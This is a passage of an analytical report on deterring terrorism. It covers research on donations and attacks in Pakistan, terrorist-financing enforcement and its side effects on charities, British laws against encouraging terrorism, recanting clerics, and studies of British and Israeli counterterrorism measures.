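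Limodio first used household surveys to check that donations rise with the silver price. In mostly Sunni areas, an increase in the price from $9 to about $16 raised the average donation from about $55 to $60. The response was strongest among people with middle incomes, which fits the explanation, because rich people pay the levy at any silver price and many poor people never pay it. In areas with few Sunnis, where the levy does not apply to most people, donations did not change with the silver price.

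He then tracked 1,750 cities month by month from 1970 to 2018, using a database of more than 14,000 attacks. Attacks became more likely in Sunni-majority cities than elsewhere in the month when Ramadan began and the month after it, and then the effect disappeared. At an average silver price, the chance of at least one attack rose by 0.24 percentage points. When silver was at about $16, it rose by a further 0.48 points. These increases are large relative to the average chance of an attack in a given city and month, which was 0.75%.

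Most of the extra attacks were bombings and armed assaults, which cost more than kidnappings, assassinations or sabotage.

| | All attacks | Bombings and armed assaults | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance in a city each month | 0.75% | 0.64% | 0.17% |
| Extra chance when silver was at about $16 | 0.48 points | 0.38 points | 0.07 points |
| Extra chance as a share of the average | 64% | 60% | About 40% |

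The last row, calculated from the published averages, makes the contrast less striking. The cheaper kinds of attack rose much less in absolute terms, but they were much rarer to begin with, and the estimate for them is imprecise. However, more detailed tests support Limodio's interpretation. When he looked at each type of weapon separately, he found that attackers had increased their use of explosives only.

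Something other than donations might connect silver to violence. For example, when fewer people pay the levy, the government has less to spend on the poor, and hardship might lead to attacks. Limodio therefore compared 29 terrorist groups operating in the same cities and months. Hardship in a city should affect all of them, whereas Sunni donations should mainly help Sunni groups. He attributes about two-thirds of the increase to Sunni groups becoming more active. He also found no effect around Eid al-Adha, when Muslims also give to charity but the silver price is irrelevant.

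### Money and recruits

Extra money might lead to attacks because groups use it to attract members. To test this, Limodio collected more than four million messages from six online forums that carried jihadist material in Pakistan between 2003 and 2012. Two judges had marked which messages in a sample tried to recruit people for violent extremism. An algorithm trained on their choices classified the rest, and Limodio matched users to 111 cities.

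Recruitment messages did not increase when donations did, but extra money led to more attacks where recruiting was already intense. When silver was expensive and recruitment was well above average, the probability of an attack was about 20% higher than with average recruitment. Limodio concludes that money and recruits complement each other. A donation helps a group that has volunteers but no explosives much more than a group with nobody to plant a bomb. Deterring donors would therefore do the most good where a group has plenty of willing recruits. However, the messages measure attempts to recruit rather than actual recruits, and the forums would miss anyone who joined through a friend or a mosque.

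### Would frightening donors have the opposite effect?

Limodio's study is strong evidence that money matters to terrorist groups, but it doesn't show that the donors Levey described were balking. Donors in the study gave more because they had escaped a tax, not in response to a threat, and many of them probably had no idea that any of the money might reach a terrorist group.

The evidence is also stronger on the effects of extra money than on those of shortages. When Limodio divided silver prices into low, middle and high, the entire increase in attacks came when prices were high. Attacks did not fall when silver was cheap and more people had to pay the levy. Extra money seems to have paid for more bombs, but groups may have responded to a modest shortfall by using savings or cutting other spending first. Frightening donors away would reduce attacks only if the resulting shortage were large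 enough.

The donors were also very different from the rich men Levey and Davis and Jenkins had in mind. The average donation rose by only about $5, so the extra money came from many people. The police could not trace them all, so a government might do better to focus on the smaller number of charities that pass the money on. Limodio found that the increase in attacks was several times larger in areas where many charities dealt in cash, which is harder to trace than checks or bank transfers.

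He cautions that the results are specific to Pakistan. They depend on local groups being unable to store or move money easily. If these groups could, extra donations in one city would not produce attacks in that city within two months. An international organization with many sources of income might react differently.

### What do suppliers and distant helpers stand to lose?

Davis and Jenkins left blank the space for what logisticians value. A smuggler or forger may have little to lose beyond his freedom and profits, but a legitimate business has customers, bank accounts and named executives. In 2006 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Kohas AG, a Swiss company it accused of obtaining goods with weapons uses for North Korea, and on the company's president. That case concerned a state's weapons program, but the Treasury can use the same measure against a terrorist group's supplier. Whether many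 such suppliers have backed out in fear is much less clear than how banks responded. Some suppliers, such as a shop that sells phones or fertilizer, may not know they are supplying terrorists.

Victims can also threaten these businesses with lawsuits. Since 1990, American law has let US nationals injured by international terrorism sue for damages. In 2016 Congress extended liability to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. Matthew Levitt, a counterterrorism scholar, supported such lawsuits in testimony that The Washington Institute published. He argued that they take money from terrorists' supporters and show other donors that they could be publicly shamed in court. Victims have since sued banks, energy and drug companies, contractors, media outlets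 and internet businesses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023).

The Supreme Court limited this threat in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* in 2023. After a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had let Islamic State use their platforms to recruit, raise money and spread its views. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing, which the family had not shown.

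Distance from an attack does not by itself protect a helper, because the Court did not require a strict connection between the help and the attack, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) points out. A company might also be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells an especially dangerous product, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability*. A seller who makes special arrangements for a known terrorist therefore faces much greater legal risk than one who treats him like any other customer. An article in Lawfare objected that the Court had effectively rewritten the statute. Congress had told judges to follow an earlier appeals court decision, and some courts had allowed liability even for ordinary arm's-length dealings.

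*Taamneh* seems lenient compared with *Humanitarian Law Project*. A volunteer who teaches a designated group to negotiate peacefully can go to prison, while a company whose platform the group uses to recruit may owe the group's victims nothing. The difference is that the volunteer knowingly works with the group, whereas the company offers the same service to everybody. This distinction makes sense for deterrence. If a company could be ruined whenever a terrorist used its product, careful companies would be almost as exposed as careless ones, and many would stop serving entire regions, much as the bank in the example drops the charity.

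Recent cases show that companies only distantly connected to terrorism are still hard to hold liable. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit that accused Deutsche Bank of facilitating Islamic State's financing. The families of three people the group killed had not adequately alleged that the bank took part in a human trafficking venture, according to Law360's *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims*. Victims have had more success against Palestinian authorities. The same month, the Supreme Court refused to halt a $656 million judgment over attacks in Israel that killed or wounded Americans, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't halt $656M judgment against the PLO and Palestinian Authority* (2026).

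Even strong cases can take decades. Law360's *25 Years After 9/11, Legal Battles Drag On* describes suits against foreign government bodies and financial institutions that courts had still not resolved by September 2026. A donor today may not worry much about a judgment in 2050. But bad publicity and legal bills come sooner, so a lawsuit can frighten a bank or a prominent businessman long before anyone wins it.

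### Couriers, petty crime and lost intelligence

Terrorists can respond to frightened banks by avoiding them. By March 2006 Levey had information that cells were relying more on petty crime and cash couriers. He also complained that some Middle Eastern governments had no control over hawala, an informal system in which brokers in different places pay out money for one another and settle their accounts later. Senator Richard Shelby described television footage of a Spanish police raid on apartments that suspected al-Qaeda cells had used. One apartment contained tens of thousands of dollars in new $100 bills, more than the estimated cost of the Madrid bombings.

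Levey thought these methods were poor substitutes for banks. Couriers get caught or steal the money, so trusting them with large sums is risky, and a few thousand euros from crime cannot support an international network. That is probably right for an organization like al-Qaeda, but a small cell may not need more. Groups can also find new sources of income. Limodio cites research showing that Mexican drug cartels turned to large-scale oil theft under government pressure. When a group funds itself through robbery or extortion, the people who pay are its victims, and threatening them would be cruel and pointless.

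Making money harder to move may also have mixed effects on violence. Limodio suggests that his findings support financial measures if they add to groups' existing difficulties and so reduce attacks. But in his account, groups attack locally partly because they cannot easily save money or send it elsewhere. Stopping a transfer might prevent an attack in the city it was meant for but leave the cell that tried to send it with more to spend at home.

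Driving terrorists out of the banks also reduces the intelligence a government can collect. Levey told senators that financial records are among the most valuable sources of intelligence on terrorist networks because "money trails do not lie". A courier carrying cash leaves a much fainter trail. The 9/11 Commission advised officials to expect less from drying up terrorists' money and more from following it. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* adds that many analysts thought the small sums the government had frozen supported this view. A government can reasonably choose to scare a donor away or to track his money, but it usually cannot do both to the same donor.

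### The cost to lawful charities and families abroad

Levey acknowledged at a 2005 hearing that enforcement had sometimes cut off relief to communities in need. Zahid Bukhari, a scholar at Georgetown University, said at the same hearing that the government had frozen millions of dollars belonging to three or four Muslim relief organizations. Some of it was zakat, which donors had given as a religious duty. Muslim groups asked to pool this money and spend it on the poor, as the donors had intended. The government did not agree, Bukhari said, and lawyers' fees used up some of the money.

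Banks caused less visible harm by cutting ties with customers and countries considered risky. John Byrne of the American Bankers Association told the hearing that if the government calls something risky without explaining how to manage the risk, banks will "react broadly and probably distance ourselves completely". Many American banks had already done this with Latvia, which he conceded was perhaps an overreaction. Regulators had also described money services businesses, including the firms many migrants use to send money home, as inherently risky. When a bank closes such a firm's account, it can become harder for families in countries like Somalia or Pakistan to receive money from relatives abroad.

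The rules gave banks little reward for careful judgment. Byrne said that examiners criticized banks for not reporting a customer even when the bank had investigated and written down its reasons. A bank that did report a customer had to file again every 90 days while the account stayed active, even if it had learned nothing new. Banks also filed 13 million reports on cash transactions each year, and Byrne estimated that 70% concerned retailers such as Wal-Mart. Byrne represented an industry that wanted less paperwork, but Shelby, a critic of lax banks, agreed that banks were trying to protect themselves by filing far too many reports.

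The number of charities the Treasury had designated by 2006, about 40, is therefore a poor measure of the harm, since a bank can close the account of an innocent charity that nobody has accused of anything. Harming innocent charities may also weaken security. In Limodio's study, areas with more charities had a smaller rise in attacks when donations increased, perhaps because most charities used the money for schools, clinics and shelter. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to target only the charities that pass cash to terrorists.

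Officials replied that they wanted to protect charities, not discourage giving. Levey said that Hamas and other groups had deliberately mixed welfare with terrorism, so aid to Palestinians needed channels that these groups could not control. He had discussed this with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and was working with the Palestinian Authority on ways to deliver the aid. Representative Ed Royce added that a minority of Muslim scholars thought zakat could pay for fighting, so some oversight was necessary. Bukhari did not object to oversight, and proposed that only recognized institutions receive American Muslims' donations and that they spend the money only on charity.

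Such an arrangement would let donors give without fear while keeping the threat against those who bypass it. It would work only if banks were willing to carry the money. Katherine Tomaszewski notes in a summary for the Charity & Security Network that *Taamneh* later gave aid groups working near terrorists some assurance that victims could not easily sue them. But the ruling did not change the criminal law on material support or require any bank to keep a charity as a customer.

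## Could clerics and recruiters be silenced or turned?

Recruiters bring a terrorist group new members, and clerics give those members a religious reason to kill. Both need an audience, so a government can find them more easily than it can find a secret donor. They also have something to lose, such as followers, a reputation for learning, a salaried post or their freedom.

### How much do clerics matter?

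In *Deadly Clerics* (2017), the political scientist Richard Nielsen cites a survey of 50 jihadist fighters in Syria, 63% of whom said that religious scholars' rulings affected their decision to fight. But members of a religious movement may give a religious reason because it sounds better than boredom or revenge. Nielsen also takes seriously the possibility that jihadists decide what to do first and find a ruling afterward. When Islamic State burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death, it issued a ruling justifying the killing, although Islamic jurists had traditionally held that only God may punish with fire. Without jihadism, the same disaffected young men might also have rebelled in the name of communism or Arab nationalism.

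A group may not need trained clerics. Hafez (2018), in a review of *Deadly Clerics*, points out that such clerics have played a relatively minor role in Islamism. Hassan al-Banna, who founded Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, began as a schoolteacher, and Sayyid Qutb, who wrote radical Islamism's best-known manifesto, was a teacher and literary critic. If laymen can also supply the justification, far more people could fill the role than just the graduates of religious universities.

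### Clerics with careers to protect

Nielsen wanted to know why some clerics preach jihad when most do not. Earlier researchers had often studied only jihadists, so they could not show how jihadists differ from others. *Deadly Clerics* therefore starts from a list of 11,000 Arabic-speaking Muslim clerics with an online presence, from which Nielsen drew a sample of 200. These clerics looked a lot like academics, as 56% had a doctorate in the Islamic sciences and 49% had worked as university professors or instructors. About 10% were jihadists, according to MIT News' *Why some Muslim clerics become jihadists*.

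*Networks, Careers, and Jihadist Ideology* (Nielsen 2017) scores each cleric's writings for support of jihadism and compares the scores with the cleric's biography. Clerics who had made few useful connections during their education were less likely to have academic careers and more likely to preach jihad. Clerics who had lost a post in the state-run universities and mosques, or had never held one, were also more likely to preach jihad. Nielsen calls this "blocked ambition". A cleric shut out of these institutions may decide that the system is rigged, and preaching jihad can bring him the supporters and funds that a university job no longer will. Nielsen also reports that jihadist-leaning rulings are popular online with Salafis, Muslims who want to return to what they see as the practice of the first generations of Islam.

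Nielsen calls his evidence circumstantial. Some clerics became jihadists before they studied religion, and a university may refuse to hire a man because his views are already extreme. Either would produce the same correlation even if blocked ambition played no part. Nielsen studied the lives of 15 clerics to see when and why they became jihadists, and he thinks his explanation fits only a minority, though an important one.

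If Nielsen is right about that minority, a lecturer with a government salary and students has a reason to keep quiet, even if he privately sympathizes with al-Qaeda. But the threat of dismissal stops working once it is carried out. In terms of the decision rule, dismissal lowers C, because the cleric has less to lose, and raises B, because a militant audience is now his best chance of a following. Nielsen notes that clerics often lose their posts because of government repression, so some governments may be turning clerics into militant preachers.

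### Britain's law against glorifying terrorism

After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a law against encouraging terrorism. The House of Lords twice rejected the part about "glorification", according to a law journal article by Ellen Parker, and Parliament did not pass the bill until March 2006.

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to publish a statement that members of the public are likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. Praise for a past attack counts if the audience could reasonably infer that they should do something similar now. Prosecutors must show that the speaker intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about doing so, but they need not show that the statement encouraged anyone. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from seven years to 15 in 2019.

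Kroenig and Pavel use this law as their main example of a direct threat that worked. Before 2005, they write, radical preachers openly supported terrorism from London mosques. Some lived in expensive neighborhoods and went shopping with their families at weekends, so they had much to lose. Once the law passed, leading preachers either left the country or almost immediately took back earlier calls for violence and spoke out against terrorism. START rated this evidence as anecdotal.

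The dates do not fit this account very well. Omar Bakri Mohammed, the founder of the radical network al-Muhajiroun, left Britain in August 2005, seven months before the law passed. A jury convicted Abu Hamza al-Masri, who had preached at the Finsbury Park mosque, in February 2006 under an 1861 law against soliciting murder. Abdullah el-Faisal went to prison and was then, according to RUSI's *Abu Qatada Leaves the United Kingdom*, deported to Jamaica. The new offense removed none of these three men, who were among the best-known preachers in the country.

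A threat can work before it becomes law, and Bakri left within days of Blair's announcement. But the government was also threatening deportation at the time. It published a list of "unacceptable behaviors" for foreign nationals, which included justifying or glorifying terrorism, and detained ten people on national security grounds. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Strongly Support Britain's Anti-Terrorist Measures* said that deportations would probably follow within days. For a Saudi or Jordanian dissident, being sent home could be much worse than a few years in a British prison.

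Kroenig and Pavel cite a 2008 article by James Brandon, a researcher in London, for the overnight change. In another article from about the same time, the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Changing Face of Salafi-Jihadi Movements in the United Kingdom*, Brandon describes two Saudi dissidents with links to al-Qaeda who had begun using only Arabic-language media and websites, which he says they did to avoid deportation. Britain had also let the exiled leaders of the Tunisian and Syrian Muslim Brotherhoods stay as long as they did not incite or plan violence. Deterrence requires this kind of bargain, in which people are punished for speaking but left alone if they keep quiet, although nobody knows whether the two Brotherhood leaders would otherwise have incited anything.

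### The preachers who came next

Brandon also found that younger preachers who sympathized with al-Qaeda were taking over from the exiles and prisoners. Many had been born in Britain, so the government could not deport them. They avoided the national press and spoke in small mosques, community centers and private houses on the edges of large towns.

One of them, a former member of al-Muhajiroun, preached for several years at an obscure mosque in East London. He left only after the trustees won a £30,000 court case to expel him. A nearby hospital then appointed him Muslim chaplain, but dismissed him after patients complained about his sermons. He moved on to gyms and community centers, and told followers that he planned to open religious schools for their children. The police had arrested him at least once, but he had not been prosecuted for any terrorism offense. At a mosque in Luton, child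 imams gave the sermons, apparently because they were too young to prosecute.

Al-Muhajiroun shows that a group of recruiters can shrink under pressure without giving up. Kenney's *What is to be Done about al-Muhajiroun?* draws on 97 interviews with 48 activists, most conducted between 2010 and 2015. The activists looked for teenagers and people in their early twenties who were searching for an identity, met them at street stalls and public talks, and invited those who were interested into closed study circles. There the recruits learned Bakri's doctrine, shared meals and made friends.

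On four occasions between 2006 and 2014, the government banned groups linked to the network, eleven in total. Activists invented new names or revived old ones that were still legal. They toned down their placards, moved talks to smaller halls that they sometimes booked under false pretenses, and put lectures online. Several of Bakri's best students replaced him in Britain, and he kept teaching from Lebanon over the internet.

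| Period | Dedicated members | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | 150 to 200 | Several hundred |
| After the 2005 crackdown | Several dozen | A little over 100 |
| During Kenney's fieldwork | A couple of dozen | Several dozen |

Deterrence may explain some of this decline, but prison also kept members off the streets, and many young activists grew up, got tired or quarreled with their parents. The small core that did most of the recruiting was much harder to deter. Police raided their homes repeatedly, courts jailed them, and newspapers and other Muslims condemned them, yet most carried on into their thirties and some into their fifties. Bad publicity was hardly a punishment, because the network sought it. Leaders invited reporters to their protests and then tried to recruit people who became curious after seeing the coverage.

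Anjem Choudary, the best known of Bakri's successors, is the clearest case of a recruiter whom prison failed to deter. A court jailed him in 2016 for inviting support for Islamic State. He left prison in 2018, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to life, with a minimum of 28 years, for directing al-Muhajiroun. The life sentence will presumably stop him from recruiting in person.

Silencing these men may also have carried a risk. Al-Muhajiroun's members believed in a "covenant of security", under which they could not attack people in Britain as long as the government protected them and let them preach. Anyone who took the covenant literally could have concluded that a ban on preaching released him from it. Bakri claimed that he had prevented violence in Britain, according to Reuters' *Radical Muslim cleric says he stopped UK violence*, but he had reason to exaggerate, and prosecutors named him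 as a leading influence on many people convicted of terrorism.

The harm the preachers did is hard to measure. The Tony Blair Institute studied 113 men in the British jihadist scene and found that 67% had links to at least one of six ideologues, including Bakri, Choudary and Abu Hamza, according to The National's *How six Islamist ideologues shaped jihadi activity in Britain*. However, the count includes links through other members of a man's cell or other recruiters. Many peaceful people who attended the same mosques might also have had links under such a loose definition.

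Civil liberties groups objected to the offense from the start. Human Rights Watch argued that there was little or no evidence that banning such speech would deter terrorism, and strong evidence that it would make people, including critics of the government, censor themselves. Kroenig and Pavel accept that the law raises difficult questions about free speech. Because the law depends on how an audience is likely to understand a statement, a Muslim speaker who wants to explain why Palestinians fight may reasonably decide to say nothing.

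### Clerics who recanted

Getting a cleric to change his mind in public might damage a group more than silencing him, and it is one way to delegitimize the group's violence. Arab governments have tried this several times, usually with clerics or leaders they had imprisoned.

Three Saudi clerics, Ali al-Khudayr, Nasir al-Fahd and Ahmad al-Khalidi, had given jihadists religious backing. Police arrested them in May 2003, the same month al-Qaeda bombed housing compounds in Riyadh. That November and December, while still in custody, they withdrew their rulings on state television in interviews with another cleric. Al-Fahd later disowned his recantation while in prison, and in 2015 he reportedly pledged allegiance to Islamic State. The violence continued after the broadcasts, and in May 2004 gunmen killed 22 people in Khobar. Al-Qaeda's Saudi campaign faded only as the security forces killed or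 captured most of its leaders over the next two years.

Egypt's Gama'a Islamiyya, which had fought the government for much of the 1990s, had a better outcome. Its imprisoned leaders called a ceasefire in July 1997. Some members ignored it, and that November gunmen killed 62 people, most of them tourists, at a temple in Luxor. The wider leadership accepted the ceasefire in 1999. From 2002 the imprisoned leaders published books arguing that their campaign had been wrong under Islamic law, and the authorities let them tour the prisons to explain this to their followers. Egypt released thousands of members over the following years. A few exiles dissented, and one announced in 2006 that he had joined al-Qaeda, but the group did not resume its campaign. In 2022 the United States removed it from its list of foreign terrorist organizations.

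The theology does not explain all of this. By 1997 the police had largely beaten the group, the Luxor massacre had disgusted many Egyptians, and the prisoners could hope for release if they renounced violence. The leaders may have changed their minds sincerely, but they also had good practical reasons to. Unlike the Saudi clerics, they commanded an organization, and most of it obeyed them.

Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, also known as Dr. Fadl, had once been the spiritual leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad, and al-Qaeda used his earlier books. By 2007 he no longer commanded anybody and was in an Egyptian prison, from which he published a long argument against much of what al-Qaeda did. One of his arguments was that a Muslim who has accepted a visa or citizenship from a non-Muslim country has made an agreement with it and may not attack its people.

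Opponents attacked Sayyid Imam's book because he wrote it in prison. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the Swiss scholar Tariq Ramadan told students in London that the argument was invalid because people in Egyptian prisons "will say anything". Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, joked about whether Egyptian cells now came with fax machines, and then wrote a book-length reply. He evidently thought some of his readers might believe Sayyid Imam. Whether Sayyid Imam's book dissuaded anyone from violence is unknown.

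Critics of extremism who were not in custody could be more convincing. Usama Hasan had trained and briefly fought in Afghanistan in 1990, and by 2007 he was preaching tolerance to 800 to 1,000 worshippers at an East London mosque. He told Brandon that people usually dismissed critics of extremism as government agents but could not say this about veterans of Afghanistan. At London Metropolitan University, the Muslim chaplain acted against extremist speakers himself after the government ignored his request for help, and he took away their audience, which no court had managed to do. By March 2008, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, members of the student Islamic society were complaining online that they could no longer invite the preachers they wanted.

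### Is delegitimization deterrence or persuasion?

*Delegitimizing al-Qaida* (Long and Wilner, 2014) argues that al-Qaeda recruits through a "metanarrative", a single story that makes sense of many separate grievances, and that the United States and its allies can weaken it by attacking the ideas behind it. Wilner counts this as deterrence because, as Sin explains, a group that values its legitimacy must weigh losing it against the benefits of violence.

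The decision rule allows for this. A bomber who begins to doubt that God will reward him sees a lower B. A leader who expects ordinary Muslims to abandon him if he bombs a market faces a higher C, even though no government will carry out the punishment.

The objection is that most of this is argument, which Davis and Jenkins ranked below threats on their ladder and Trager and Zagorcheva did not count as deterrence. The distinction is a good one because threats are conditional, and Sayyid Imam did not offer to withdraw his book if al-Qaeda behaved better. *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda* (Kamolnick 2012) also proposes persuasion, using arguments from Islamic law to undermine al-Qaeda's recruitment. A young man who reads such arguments and decides that killing civilians is a sin has not been deterred, because he no longer wants to do it.

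A leader who fears losing his supporters, by contrast, may still think the bombing justified. *Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi, 2010) describes a similar case. Mass killings of Muslims in al-Qaeda's name alienated the people it hoped to win over, and its leaders, worried about their standing, told Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of its Iraqi branch, to stop. This suggests that leaders do fear losing legitimacy. But Zarqawi's men kept killing Iraqi civilians, even after his death in 2006. If al-Qaeda's appeal declined in those years, its own bombings may also have discredited it more than the scholars did.

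Persuading recruits and threatening a leader's reputation are both called deterrence, but they have different requirements. Persuasion needs a speaker whom recruits trust, and it doesn't depend on the group believing that restraint will be rewarded. Deterring a leader through his reputation requires that his supporters turn on him when he kills civilians and at least partly forgive him when he stops. A government that discredits him whatever he does may still put off recruits, but it gives him no reason to hold back.

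### Recruiters online

Preachers no longer need a mosque to reach followers. Anas el-Abboubi, a young rapper in Italy, heard of Choudary through the press, asked him over social media how to spread radical ideas, and joined online sessions that Bakri led, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. Threatening a cleric can stop him from giving new sermons, but recordings of his old ones remain available. An American drone killed the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011, yet his lectures went on influencing attackers in the United States for years. A British man who called himself the "Father of Terrorism" posted material glorifying bin Laden, Abu Hamza and Abu Qatada, and received three years and three months in prison, according to QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Roger Smart successfully prosecutes "Father of Terrorism"*.

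Some online recruiters have no clerical standing. The Terrorgram collective was a loose network of white supremacist channels on the messaging service Telegram that published manuals and celebrated mass killers as saints. A teenager who shot two people dead in Bratislava in 2022 credited the collective in his manifesto, according to the Counter Extremism Project. Britain banned it in April 2024, making membership or inviting support punishable by up to 14 years in prison. That September, American prosecutors charged two alleged leaders with soliciting murder and hate crimes, and one pleaded guilty the following year. The network offered its members fame among like-minded strangers, and a criminal trial may increase that fame.

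British courts still use the 2006 offense, but the people they sentence for it are often very different from the preachers of "Londonistan". In February 2026 a 36-year-old man from Cleckheaton received four years and nine months for several terrorism offenses, including encouragement (Counter Terrorism Policing, 2026). In September a court in Manchester jailed a 24-year-old for encouragement. A University of Southampton dataset of children prosecuted for terrorism includes a 17-year-old from Wales whom a jury convicted of both encouragement and preparing an attack. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) lists online inspiration, lone plotters and the involvement of children among the main features of recent British terrorism. A teenager posting online has no pulpit or career to protect and may not know that the offense exists.

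Twenty years after the law passed, the government asked the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to find out how well it works. The reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover whether arrests under section 1 fail to lead to prosecutions and, if so, why, as well as how the offense should operate online. The reviewer was still inviting comments at the end of November 2026.

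## What happened when sympathizers were threatened?

Most people who sympathize with a militant group never take part in its attacks, but a group that loses their support has fewer recruits and fewer places to hide. The Armenian militant group ASALA, for example, quickly reduced its attacks after the Armenian diaspora stopped supporting it. For sympathetic populations, Davis and Jenkins mostly suggested persuasion and inducements, such as aid and a peace process, but governments have often used force and criminal law instead.

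### What do sympathizers give a group?

Passive approval means agreeing with a group's cause or its violence without acting to support it. It gives the group little direct help, but recruits tend to come from people who already approve.

Shelter and silence help a group more immediately, because they protect its members from arrest. A family might lend a fighter a room, or a shopkeeper might recognize a wanted man and say nothing. But people who keep silent may not be sympathizers. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) point out in *Moving Beyond Deterrence* that some fear the group will retaliate against informers.

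Public support, such as marching with a group's flag or honoring its dead, gives members status and encourages others to join. *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) argues that status and money from supporters help explain why people fight for groups that almost never achieve their goals.

They also argue that supporters may not want the group to win. Suppose a government's policy is at 0 on some scale, the supporters want 4 and the group wants 10. The policy is now 4 points from what the supporters want, but it would be 6 points away if the group won. They may still back some attacks if they expect the government to respond by moving to 3. That concession would give the supporters three-quarters of what they want, but the group less than a third. If the supporters then stop helping and the group can't fight without them, the violence ends. Real groups sometimes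 can fight on, because they have savings or turn to crime.

### Why are sympathizers so hard to threaten?

Each sympathizer contributes little and is easy to replace. Frightening one family out of sheltering fighters achieves nothing if a hundred others would do it, so a government has to frighten most of the community. It cannot investigate everyone, which makes curfews and mass arrests tempting. But these also hurt people who have done nothing, so they can weaken the government's threat and make new enemies.

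As an invented example, suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 hide fighters, and the army detains 1,000 residents at random. On average, it catches ten of the helpers and 990 other people. Everyone faces the same 10% risk whether or not they help, so the threat of detention gives nobody a reason to stop helping. If ten of the 990 innocent detainees become angry enough to start hiding fighters, the town has as many helpers as before.

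Threatening people for their silence can also fail because the group can threaten them too. A shopkeeper who risks a month in jail for saying nothing and death for informing will probably say nothing.

Dugan and Chenoweth describe several ways punishment can cause backlash. People the state treats as outlaws may start to think of themselves that way, and others may defy a government they no longer see as legitimate. Attackers may also switch methods. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but hostage-taking rose.

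However, punishing a whole community does not always backfire. Dugan and Chenoweth cite research by Jason Lyall, who found that indiscriminate state violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. One possible reason is that fighters who would accept their own deaths still care what happens to the people they claim to fight for. Collective punishment relies on that concern, and it raises the same moral objection as house demolitions.

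### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

From the late 1960s, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other republican groups used violence to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland. They depended on shelter and silence in Catholic neighborhoods. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) used a statistical model of the time between republican attacks to estimate whether the risk of another attack rose or fell after each of six British measures between 1969 and 1992.

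| Measure | What Britain did | Risk of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls curfew, 1970 | Confined residents of a Catholic district of Belfast for about 36 hours and searched their homes | No clear change |
| Internment, from 1971 | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Rose |
| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Used more than 30,000 troops to retake neighborhoods that republicans controlled | Fell |
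| Criminalization and "Ulsterization", from 1976 | Treated jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and made local police responsible for security | Rose |
| Loughall, 1987 | Killed eight IRA members in an ambush | No clear change |
| Gibraltar, 1988 | Killed three IRA members | Rose |

Backlash was therefore more common than deterrence, but the punishment of innocent people does not fully explain it. Internment fits that explanation, because it alienated Catholics and brought recruits to the IRA. The Falls curfew punished a whole district, but the risk of attacks did not clearly change. Criminalization applied to people imprisoned for terrorism, and the Gibraltar operation killed three IRA members, yet the risk rose after both.

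Sympathizers may have cared more about whether the treatment seemed fair than about whether the targets were guilty. Prisoners fought for years against being treated as ordinary criminals, and in 1981 ten of them died on hunger strike. Many people who would not have joined the IRA mourned them.

Operation Motorman is the one apparent success, but it may have worked more through denial or disruption than by frightening families out of sheltering fighters. Once troops occupied a neighborhood, the IRA had more trouble using it as a base, whatever the residents wanted.

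The study also cannot show how much any single measure changed the violence, because each happened only once and there was no comparable place without it. On Bloody Sunday in January 1972, less than six months after internment began, soldiers shot dead 13 people at an anti-internment march. Later attacks may have been a response to the shootings as much as to the detentions. Motorman came ten days after IRA bombs killed nine people in Belfast, so public disgust could explain part of the decline. Governments also tend to take drastic steps when violence is at its worst, and violence often falls from a peak even without them.

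The six cases are good evidence that harsh measures do not reliably deter attacks. They are weaker evidence about sympathizers, because the outcome measured was the timing of attacks, not the number of people willing to help the attackers.

### Did punishment or conciliation work better in Israel?

Dugan and Chenoweth think governments concentrate too much on making terrorism costly and too little on making restraint worthwhile. Their argument adds a term to the qC > pB rule. If r is the probability that the government will deliver a reward for restraint and R is what the reward is worth, a person holds back when

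qC + rR > pB

Suppose pB is 10 and qC is 4, so the threat of punishment alone is too weak. A reward worth 20 would be enough if the person thought they had more than a 30% chance of getting it. As with the offer of autonomy to the MILF, the person must also expect to lose the reward if the violence continues.

To test this, the researchers used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli government actions toward Palestinians and other non-state groups. Assistants then checked the results by hand and corrected errors in about 30% of cases, which left 6,070 actions. The researchers classified each action as conciliatory (such as releasing prisoners or lifting curfews), neutral, or repressive (such as making arrests or imposing curfews). They also recorded whether each action singled out suspects or affected uninvolved people.

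The study compared Israel's actions toward Palestinians each month with the number of Palestinian attacks on Israelis the following month. The data covered 1,208 attacks between June 1987 and December 2004, with a gap in 1993 because that year's records were lost. The analysis allowed for the number of attacks in each of the previous four months and for differences between the first intifada, the calmer Oslo years and the second intifada.

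| Israeli action | Average per month | Estimated change in next month's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Repression of suspects | 4.1 | 1.6% more per extra action, not statistically significant |
| Repression affecting everyone | 13.8 | 0.5% more per extra action, not statistically significant |
| Conciliation toward suspects | 1.5 | 0.6% fewer per extra action, not statistically significant |
| Conciliation toward everyone | 6.0 | More attacks at first, then fewer beyond about 8.5 actions |

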